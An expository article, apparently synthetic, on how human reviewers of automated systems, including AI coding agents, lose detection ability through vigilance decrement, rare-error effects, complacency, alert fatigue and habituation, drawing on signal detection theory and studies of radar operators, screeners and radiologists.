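# Vigilance Decrement and Approval Fatigue as Automated Systems Grow More Reliable

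## Human review of automated work and the ways it can weaken

In human review of automated work, a person checks what a machine does and can stop or correct it. Pilots do this with autopilots, plant operators with chemical processes, and programmers with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a standard that a person who watches the screen but catches nothing does not meet. But a system that rarely errs gives its reviewer few errors to catch, and therefore little practice at catching them.

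### Watching and approving

A reviewer, meaning anyone who monitors an automated system or approves what it does, may have either of two jobs.

One way to review automated work is to watch the system while it runs. A partly automated car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road in case it makes a mistake. For most of the trip, the car needs nothing from the driver. Some cars test for attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, but *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat the test by placing an object on the wheel.

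The other job is to approve individual actions before they happen. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, describe a typical case in which a coding agent stops midway through a task to request permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), and the developer approves or rejects it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who write about AI oversight describe someone who approves a system's actions as "in the loop" and someone who watches it as "on the loop". A watcher who misses an error leaves no trace, while an approver who misses one leaves a recorded approval. An approval prompt requires a click, but it can't ensure that anyone reads it. People who are careful in one kind of checking also aren't necessarily careful in another. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers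 who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how people monitor automated systems. It is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must check that the automatic systems are working and call someone or take over if they are not. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice by the time they need to take over.

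Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring. Someone must then notice when the alarm stops working, but the operator is poorly placed to do so because people do not effectively monitor automatic systems that have worked acceptably for a long time. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for the drift it causes until the drift is too large to correct.

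The traditional fix for inattention was to make operators keep a log, which forces them to look at the dials. Bainbridge objects that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", so the log looks the same whether or not the operator was paying attention.

Bainbridge thought a more serious problem was that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer can make them faster and take more factors into account than a person can, so nobody can check them in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why the company should rely on human judgment for that if it bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough. Bainbridge also rejected making the computer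 fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it.

Bainbridge ran no experiment, and she states the half-hour limit more firmly than the data support. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's two-hour watches, detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly, so it was still far from failing completely after half an hour. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on the limit. It requires only that people attend less to what seldom goes wrong and lose the ability to judge work they no longer do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents and adds that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

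Despite these problems, Bainbridge did not want to remove the operator. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and treat the variability of human work as an asset, because people improvise to fill the gaps between the work designers imagined and the work people actually face. On that view, there can be a good case for keeping a person who is mediocre at detecting errors, though the usual case for review is that the reviewer will catch them.

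### Counting what a reviewer catches

Four quantities describe how well a review works. The error rate, *p*, is the share of the system's actions that are wrong or harmful. The detection rate, *h*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of sound actions that the reviewer rejects. Escaped errors are those the reviewer misses, and their share of all actions is *p*(1 − *h*).

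Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong, so the error rate *p* is 2%. The reviewer catches 15 of the 20, so the catch rate *h* is 75%. The reviewer also rejects 49 of the 980 correct actions, so the false rejection rate *f* is 5%. The remaining five errors get through, which is 0.5% of all actions (0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005). Fewer than a quarter of the reviewer's 64 rejections were correct, and a record like that invites pressure to approve actions with less scrutiny.

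An organisation usually sees little besides the reviewer's rejections. If the reviewer catches only three errors in the next 1,000 actions, the system may have improved and made just four, so that *h* is still 75% and one error escaped. Or it may have made 20 again, so that *h* has dropped to 15% and 17 escaped. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, as a sign of growing acquiescence, but a better agent would also produce fewer disagreements. The organisation needs an independent count of errors to tell the two apart. Because escaped errors depend on both *p* and *h*, a more reliable system lets fewer through only if detection does not fall too far along with the error rate.

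### Five processes that lower detection

People use "fatigue" and "complacency" loosely for at least five processes that can each lower *h*. These processes have different causes, and greater reliability does not affect them all in the same way.

| Process | What it grows with | Expected effect of a system that errs less |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time spent on one watch | Probably somewhat worse; mixed evidence |
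| Low-prevalence effect | Rarity of errors | Worse |
| Automation complacency | Trust built on past success, plus competing tasks | Worse |
| Alert fatigue | Alerts that need no action | Worse if the alarm stays as it is |
| Habituation | Repetition without consequence | Slightly worse, unless prompts become fewer |

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection over a single watch. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and Hemmerich and colleagues describe the main explanations: difficult discriminations drain a limited mental resource, monotony lets the mind wander, or people weigh the value of continuing against other things they could attend to. Rest can at least partly restore performance, which distinguishes the vigilance decrement from the other ways human review can weaken.

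Whether greater reliability deepens the decline is less clear. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tasks, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell an error from a sound case, written *d′*) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before reporting an error, written *c*). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1960s experiment in which observers looked for rows of disks with one disk slightly too large. These rows made up 2% to 36% of displays. Observers' sensitivity held steady over the watch, but their criterion became stricter, and more so when targets were rarer. This suggests that a more reliable system, whose errors would be rarer, would steepen the decline. However, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered about as much whether or not the automation was reliable.

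The low-prevalence effect is the rise in the share of targets missed when targets are rare, and it can occur without a long watch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that established it, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. For a reviewer, that share is *p*, which falls as the system grows more reliable, so reliability makes the effect worse almost by definition. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

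The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets is that those who rarely find anything become readier to answer "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges this. In the study, 60 people searched for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays, and were asked after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses in most of the analyses. If so, rarity and inattention overlap heavily, but they can't be the same thing. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites experiments that mixed a common target and a rare one in the same session, so that alertness was equal for both, and people generally still missed the rare one more often.

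Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than its failures warrant, because of what the person has learned about the system. One user interviewed about everyday AI for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Complacency usually requires something else to be competing for the person's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, places it in situations where the person also has manual tasks to do. Complacency therefore depends on where people direct their attention, whereas the vigilance decrement can set in while they have nothing else to do.

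Greater reliability should make complacency worse, since a good record produces it, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites several studies in which it did. The phrase "less than its failures warrant" in the definition is hard to apply, because checking a machine less often when it seldom fails is sensible up to a point, and someone has to decide where that point is. A related problem is automation bias, which means accepting a system's wrong advice or failing to act because the system gave no warning.

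Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts when many of them need no action. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes the concept as poorly defined and gives two hypotheses to explain it. The first is that clinicians have too much to sort through, and the second is that they grow insensitive to an alert they have seen many times.

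How greater reliability affects alerts depends on whether the system or its alarm has improved. For example, if a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 actions, an alarm that flags every error and 5% of sound actions fires 69 times, and 29% of those alerts are real (the alarm's positive predictive value). If the system improves and makes only two errors, the same alarm still fires about 52 times, but only 4% of the alerts are real. Improving the alarm instead, so that it flags fewer sound actions, would reduce the number of false alerts reviewers have to check.

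Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. It overlaps with the second of Ancker and colleagues' hypotheses, but it requires neither a heavy workload nor false alarms. A reviewer can stop noticing a permission prompt by its fiftieth appearance, even if it accurately describes the agent's proposed action. If an agent prompts for every action, reducing its errors from 20 to two per 1,000 actions raises the number of harmless prompts only from 980 to 998, but it lengthens the runs of harmless prompts between errors from about 50 to about 500. Reducing the number of prompts would do more to limit habituation than using a less reliable agent.

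Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests with less and less scrutiny after many routine ones, is best understood as a product of habituation and perhaps complacency. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and should not be mistaken for growing trust. Approval logs alone do not show which of these reasons led someone to approve a request.

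### Can detection fall close to zero while the review stays in force?

On the figures so far alone, *h* would stay well above zero. People who searched for targets at 1% prevalence found 70% of them, and the detection rate of Mackworth's observers levelled off. But those people had come to a laboratory to look. In ordinary work, detection depends on both the share of actions the reviewer examines and the share of errors they catch in those actions. A reviewer who properly examines one action in ten and catches 70% of the errors there has an *h* of 7%, unless they pick actions that are more likely to contain errors. Complacency and habituation both reduce the share examined, and nothing obvious stops that share from falling.

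Reviewers who miss defects may not be able to report the problem. In a laboratory study, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the visible checks did not reveal. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They failed to resolve the hidden defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, giving an *h* of 39%, which is poor but well above zero. In 34 of those 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five, so their ratings would not have revealed most of the failures.

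*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, asserts that oversight can decay in this way long before any particular failure gets through, but does not measure how often that happens. A nominal review is one that an organisation still requires and records but that catches few errors or none. The question is whether ordinary review becomes nominal as systems improve, before anyone has decided to stop reviewing.

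## How attention declines during a watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews used airborne radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the National Research Council's *Workload Transition*, reports that the operators were well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch. Norman Mackworth began studying why in 1943. Research on the vigilance decrement started with the laboratory test he devised, and he published the results in 1948.

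### Mackworth's clock test

The test imitated the sweep of a radar display. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the observer had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour, so skips made up roughly 0.7% to 1% of the pointer's movements. Observers usually watched for two hours.

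*Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the steep early drop in the observers' accuracy at about 10 percent. Shalev calls the drop drastic, which seems too strong. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two it fell from roughly 70% to just over 50%. Still, a drop from 85% to 75% means that observers miss 25 of every 100 signals instead of 15, an increase of two-thirds.

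Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A 30-minute break after the first 30 minutes fully restored performance. In another version, observers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting worsened their overall performance, but detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message urging them to try harder. Telling observers to expect more signals once a simulated aircraft entered a "danger zone" made no difference. The telephone message may therefore have helped by interrupting the watch, regardless of its content. Noyes adds, in a short history of the field, that feedback improved performance and that amphetamines did so in the short term.

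Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies that used simple visual signals. Performance declined quickly, and the decline had essentially ended after about 35 minutes. It was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, and larger for moving ones, such as Mackworth's pointer. Teichner attributed the difference to eye fatigue. If he is right, Mackworth's experiment, the best-known demonstration of the vigilance decrement, partly measured eye fatigue, and the performance of a reviewer reading text on a screen might decline less.

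Teichner considered the data poor. Few of the studies had established how well people could detect the signal when fresh, and many averaged detection over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which blurs the part of the watch where most of the loss occurs. The smooth curve is also a group average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it, so a supervisor can't use it to predict when a particular person will start to miss signals.

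### What makes the decline steeper or shallower

Performance depends heavily on the event rate, the number of things per minute that the observer has to inspect, nearly all of which are harmless. When events come faster, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately, and their performance tends to decline more steeply over the watch. If the number of signals stays the same, a faster stream also makes each event less likely to be a signal, but faster events still impair performance when experimenters hold that likelihood constant. Irregular timing also impairs performance, probably because observers can no longer rest between events.

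Memory load can add to the effect of pace. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1979 experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so they could judge each sound on its own. Others heard a tone every time and listened for a slightly louder one, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Detections fell in all the groups, but only those who had to remember the loudness at the faster pace became worse at telling signals from other sounds. Klein and Feltmate doubt that memory is the reason, because those listeners heard nearly the same tone over and over and their response to it may have weakened.

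Whatever the reason, a person who checks a fast stream of an agent's actions against rules held in memory is more like that last group than like the others.

More frequent signals raise overall detection, but modest changes in frequency do not seem to prevent it from declining over time. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch a stream of pictures and respond whenever one stayed on screen for 1,200 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the pictures, and detection still declined over time. Even 10% is far above the error rate of a reliable system, so the study provides little evidence about very rare errors.

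Stronger and longer-lasting signals are easier to catch and make performance more stable. In one experiment, making the sounds louder halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of it. The effect of complexity is less clear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a study in which people monitored three displays at once and began to decline from the first signal. But in other experiments, people monitored between six and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals at a steady rate. Practice can also keep performance stable, as it did for people who had trained for several hundred trials, until detection was automatic.

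Short breaks may be enough to reduce the decline in attention. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. Letting people control the pace of the task also helps, according to Hemmerich and colleagues. Many reviewers who approve items one at a time could set their own pace.

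### Why attention declines

One family of theories holds that watching drains a limited mental resource. If so, the decline should be steeper when the task is harder or the person is short of sleep, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments that found both. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that observers rate the workload of these tasks near the top of a standard NASA scale, generally higher than that of mental arithmetic. In one study, observers' self-reported fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch.

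The weakness of these theories is that researchers seldom specify what the resource is. One candidate is the glucose available to active neurons. But in some experiments low blood sugar did not impair sustained attention, so proponents of this idea must assume that the brain can draw on a reserve.

Underload theories blame monotony instead, and predict that attention will decline more on an easier, duller task and that variety will help. Experiments also support this view. People report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and they have performed better when researchers made the task more engaging. Both theories could be right if too much and too little demand are each harmful. One study found a pronounced decline at low and high mental load and none in between, but later work has not always reproduced this pattern.

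According to the opportunity-cost account, attention declines because people unconsciously keep weighing whether watching is still worthwhile, and they favor the alternatives more often as the watch goes on. On this account, no mental resource runs out, so raising the stakes should restore performance even late in a watch. The jump in performance after Mackworth's telephone call fits this prediction and is harder to explain if observers have exhausted a resource. However, rewards during a watch have helped only briefly, which the account does not obviously predict.

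The resource-control account, a related theory, also assumes that the supply of mental resources stays constant. In this theory, the mind wanders by default, and people become less able to keep their thoughts on the task. Hemmerich and colleagues consider its explanation for that loss of control rather abstract.

Some of the decline may come from learning. Observers who at first expect too many signals will report too many, then become more cautious as they discover how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1978 analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this idea. It is more plausible because, according to Teichner, participants generally practised with signals at a much higher rate than in the test. But learning cannot explain all of the decline, because Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break, and a break gives people no reason to forget how rare the signals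 were.

These theories have different implications for someone reviewing an increasingly reliable system. If attention declines because difficult judgments exhaust the reviewer, fewer errors will make little difference as long as the amount to inspect stays the same. If it declines because of boredom or a poor return on effort, fewer errors should worsen the decline, because finding errors is the main thing that relieves the boredom and rewards the effort. Klein and Feltmate do not expect any single explanation to cover all the data, and think several processes often operate at once.

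### Less able to see a signal, or less willing to report it

Detections may fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion becomes stricter, and the remedy depends on the cause. Encouraging reviewers to report doubtful cases could help if they have become reluctant to do so, but it would help much less if they can no longer tell errors from sound work.

It is hard to tell from false alarms whether detections decline because observers lose sensitivity or because they adopt a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. But observers in most vigilance experiments raise hardly any false alarms to begin with, so the number has little room to fall.

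Suppose an observer at first catches 80% of signals and wrongly reports one harmless event in 1,000, but later catches only 60% of signals. If only the criterion has changed, the standard model implies that the false alarm rate has fallen to about one in 8,500. Half an hour of Mackworth's clock has about 1,800 movements, so the observer would make roughly two false alarms at the first rate and close to none at the second. Researchers cannot tell from counts that small whether the observer has become more cautious or less able to see the signal.

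Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity to signals during a watch or only become less willing to report them. Klein and Feltmate recount that Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion for reporting signals that year, with no loss of sensitivity. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell when observers watched a clock hand that moved continuously and occasionally paused. A 1970 review listed more than ten studies with no fall in sensitivity, but a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss in the vast majority of them.

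In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this apparent loss of sensitivity was an artifact of low false alarm rates. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in words for other creatures, which were similar enough to tempt people into false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and these lures, they found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked large parts of the older literature. Klein and Feltmate agree about the overlooked literature, but accept that low false alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall.

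A third possibility is that the person has stopped looking. Someone who looks away or daydreams for a minute reports nothing during that time, which lowers both detections and false alarms and can look like a mixture of the other two changes. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani tried to separate the three by measuring how detection varied with signal strength. An attentive person should catch nearly all strong signals, so missing them suggests lapses of attention. McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

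Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend the picture-stream task because it produces a decline within about three minutes, so researchers can repeat it several times in a session. They also suggest changing the instructions or rewards to produce more false alarms. In the experiment with 56 people, Skinner and colleagues found that sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter, though lapses could explain some of the measured fall in sensitivity.

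Teichner objected to the method, arguing that signal detection theory assumes observers know how likely a signal is, which people in these experiments usually do not. Making signals faint enough to provoke false alarms also changes the question researchers originally set out to answer, which was why people miss things they can normally see.

The evidence for a stricter criterion is stronger than that for a general loss of sensitivity, although sensitivity may well fall in some fast, difficult tasks. Lapses may be the worst of the three for human review, because a clearer display and encouragement to report doubtful cases cannot help someone who is not looking at the screen.

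### Evidence from monitoring jobs

For *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026) searched several databases for empirical studies of vigilance at work and found only twelve. The studies covered the military, healthcare, nuclear operations, air traffic control and lifeguarding. Performance consistently deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. Expertise and working memory capacity affected the results. But most of the evidence came from laboratory simulations, and the researchers identified a gap in knowledge about long-term vigilance at work.

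The effects in those studies were large, often above 0.7 on a measure called partial eta squared. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) take this to mean that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. That overstates the result, because partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other factors. When researchers test the same people repeatedly, it also usually leaves out stable differences between them.

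Lifeguards are one of the clearer examples. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker describe a study in which lifeguards' performance began to fall after as little as five minutes of continuous monitoring. Experience, working memory and the number of bathers changed the size of the decline but did not eliminate it. Some of their other examples are less relevant. Radiologists, for example, were slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, but night shifts combine long hours with lost sleep, so we can't separate out the effect of a continuous watch.

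Soldiers on simulated sentry duty took longer to detect pop-up targets as a three-hour watch went on. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker say the field has yet to agree on limits for continuous monitoring based on this research.

Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters impose an artificial watch and then measure how people fail at it. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker acknowledge research suggesting that some experienced operators, including staff at nuclear plants, can reduce the decline by drawing on their knowledge of the system and its procedures. Hemmerich and colleagues reply to Hancock by citing studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection also worsened over time. These studies and the wartime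 radar reports make it hard to dismiss the decrement as a laboratory effect, but they do not show how large it is on an ordinary working day, when people can talk, move around and set their own pace.

### Months of review and occasional prompts

A break can undo the vigilance decrement, so the decrement doesn't explain why a reviewer who goes home every evening would catch fewer errors in June than in January.

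The vigilance decrement doesn't explain much about a developer who answers a permission prompt a few times an hour, because the developer isn't keeping watch between prompts and each prompt interrupts whatever they are doing. It is more relevant to someone who watches a live feed or works through a long queue without stopping.

In vigilance experiments, the effect of signal frequency carries over from one session to another. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who had trained with rare signals later detected fewer signals than people who had trained with common ones, even when signals were common in the test. Their training had given them less reason to expect a signal, though they had not been watching any longer than the others.

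## Why rare errors are missed more often

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance experiments, in which signals come and go, with screening work, in which an image stays up until the expert moves on. An observer who glanced away from Mackworth's clock could miss a skip because it lasted only an instant. A radiologist can study a mammogram for as long as needed, and a developer can do the same with a command that an agent wants to run. Yet people also miss a larger share of targets in screening work when targets are rare. Some of these misses would occur even if the reviewer never got tired or bored, because it is often right to report fewer errors when errors are rare.

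### The best criterion for rare errors

Signal detection theory starts from the fact that sound work sometimes looks suspicious and faulty work sometimes looks fine. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, on a scale marked in standard deviations. Impressions of sound items form a bell curve, and impressions of errors form another of the same width, centered higher on the scale. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the two centers. The criterion (*c*) is the reviewer's threshold for reporting an error, measured from the midpoint between them. With *d′* = 2 and *c* = 0, the reviewer catches 84% of errors and rejects 16% of sound items. Raising *c* lowers both percentages.

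The best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Before the reviewer looks, the odds that an item is an error are *p*/(1 − *p*). An impression at level *x* multiplies those odds by *e* to the power *d′x*, which is the ratio of the two curves' heights at that level. Rejecting the item is worthwhile when the odds of an error times the cost of a miss exceed the cost of a false alarm, meaning the rejection of a sound item. At the best criterion the two sides are equal, so

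*c* = ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / *d′*

For a reviewer with *d′* = 2, the formula gives these results:

| Error rate *p* | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion *c* | Errors caught *h* | Sound items rejected *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
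| 0.1% | 99 | 1.16 | 44% | 1.6% |

An ideal reviewer who counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad therefore lets nine errors in ten through when *p* is 1%. This reviewer still makes fewer mistakes in total than one who keeps the criterion at the midpoint. In 1,000 items with ten errors, the first makes between nine and ten mistakes on average, and the second makes about 159, nearly all of them rejections of sound work.

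A missed error often does far more harm than a false alarm. When 1% of items are wrong, there are 99 sound items for every error, so if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion returns to the midpoint and the reviewer again catches 84% of errors. If the system improves until only one item in 1,000 is wrong, a miss has to be 999 times as harmful to keep detection at 84%. If it is still 99 times as harmful, detection under the best criterion falls to 44%.

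Reviewers respond to the consequences they face themselves. Rejecting sound work quickly brings them delays and complaints, while an error they miss may surface months later in someone else's department. A reviewer can therefore respond sensibly to these consequences and, without any lapse of attention, still miss far more errors than the organisation would want.

Detection also depends on sensitivity. With equal costs and *p* at 1%, an ideal reviewer with a *d′* of 3 catches 49% of errors, while one with a *d′* of 1 catches practically none, because almost no impression is strong enough to outweigh the odds. Making errors easier to recognize therefore helps in two ways, because it makes them stand out more and lets the reviewer act on weaker suspicions.

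People do respond to rewards, though apparently less than to rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. When reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

### What happened when researchers made targets rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the experiment that established the low-prevalence effect, with misses rising from 7% to 30% as targets became rarer. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff compare its displays to the images that airport baggage screeners view. In a later experiment, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, but not bombs, which untrained people find too hard to spot. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags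 contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when 2% did, according to *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by one of the experimenters.

To show people 20 weapons, an experimenter needs 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence but only 40 at 50%, so comparing the two could confuse the effect of rarity with the effect of a long session. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert separated these effects in 2010 by making prevalence rise and fall in a smooth wave over 1,000 searches. According to their abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people's criterion followed the wave, while their sensitivity did not change. Tiredness would not rise and fall with prevalence. In another search, where 98% of bags contained a target, the bias reversed and people raised more false alarms.

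Professional screeners show the effect too. Wolfe and colleagues asked newly trained airport screeners to search five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that threats were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding threats in that set, even after working through three others, and stayed better in the fifth, when threats were scarce again. So detection depended partly on what the screeners had come to expect, as it did for people in vigilance experiments who had trained with rare signals.

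The most realistic test, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), added 100 mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half of the mammograms showed a cancer. This raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' work only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported recognizing a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

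The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were detectable. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about an experiment. But interruptions or time pressure might explain it. If the radiologists had only become stricter, a change large enough to explain the fall in detections should also have cut their false positives to about 10%, but they stayed at 20%. With 50 healthy cases, that gap is five mammograms, so it is weak evidence of lower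 sensitivity in the clinic.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists were too strict. In the standard model, their error rates in the clinic fit an ideal observer who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing 30% of cancers is too many only if the true ratio is higher. Evans and colleagues say that caution about reporting rare events is usually adaptive, but may not be in medical screening.

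Nearly all this research concerns pictures, but in *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied email. Participants did a simulated clerical job that involved 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks, depending on the participant's group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each person in that group received only three attacks, so the experiment can compare groups but provides little evidence about any one employee.

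A mail filter that removes more attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, so employees become more likely to fall for each one that gets through. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox and add that an attacker could exploit it by keeping attacks scarce.

### How far the criterion moves

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. People's criterion for reporting a target was much stricter when targets were rarer (Hedges' *g* = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and the minus sign here means that the criterion was higher at low prevalence. If criteria follow a bell curve, the typical person at low prevalence had a stricter criterion than about 96% of people at medium prevalence. This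 difference does not convert directly into a number of extra misses.

Sensitivity barely differed, with an estimate of 0.13 and an interval from −0.11 to 0.37. The analysis also estimated the range in which the results of future studies should fall. For the criterion, this range was −3.50 to −0.10, which is entirely on the strict side. The range for sensitivity was −0.66 to 0.92, so sensitivity could still change in either direction on a particular task.

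The shift was about as large for professionals as for novices, and neither the kind of image nor the time limit made a reliable difference. It was larger when experimenters told people after each search whether they had been right (*p* = .034). Caruso and colleagues ran 24 regressions, and about one would reach .05 by chance. But the effect of feedback was their main question, and experiments that vary feedback directly support the result. Feedback given only after a block of searches had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

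Some evidence suggests that the pooled figure is too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, as would happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished, and a standard test for this pattern was significant (*p* = .013). Caruso and colleagues think that differences between the studies' methods are the likelier cause, and that missing studies could hardly overturn such a large effect. They are probably right about the effect's direction, but its size is less certain because the largest and most precise studies found the smallest shifts. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible results because they didn't have enough data.

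For increasingly reliable systems, the biggest gap in the evidence is at the lowest prevalences. The meta-analysis included no condition below 1%, and in most of its low-prevalence conditions, 2% to 5% of displays held a target. Within its range, the shift grew roughly in a straight line, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point difference in prevalence. If that line continued below 1%, going from 1% to 0.1% would make almost no difference, because the two are less than a point apart. Under the formula for the best criterion, the shift would be much larger, because the criterion depends on the odds of a target, which fall about tenfold.

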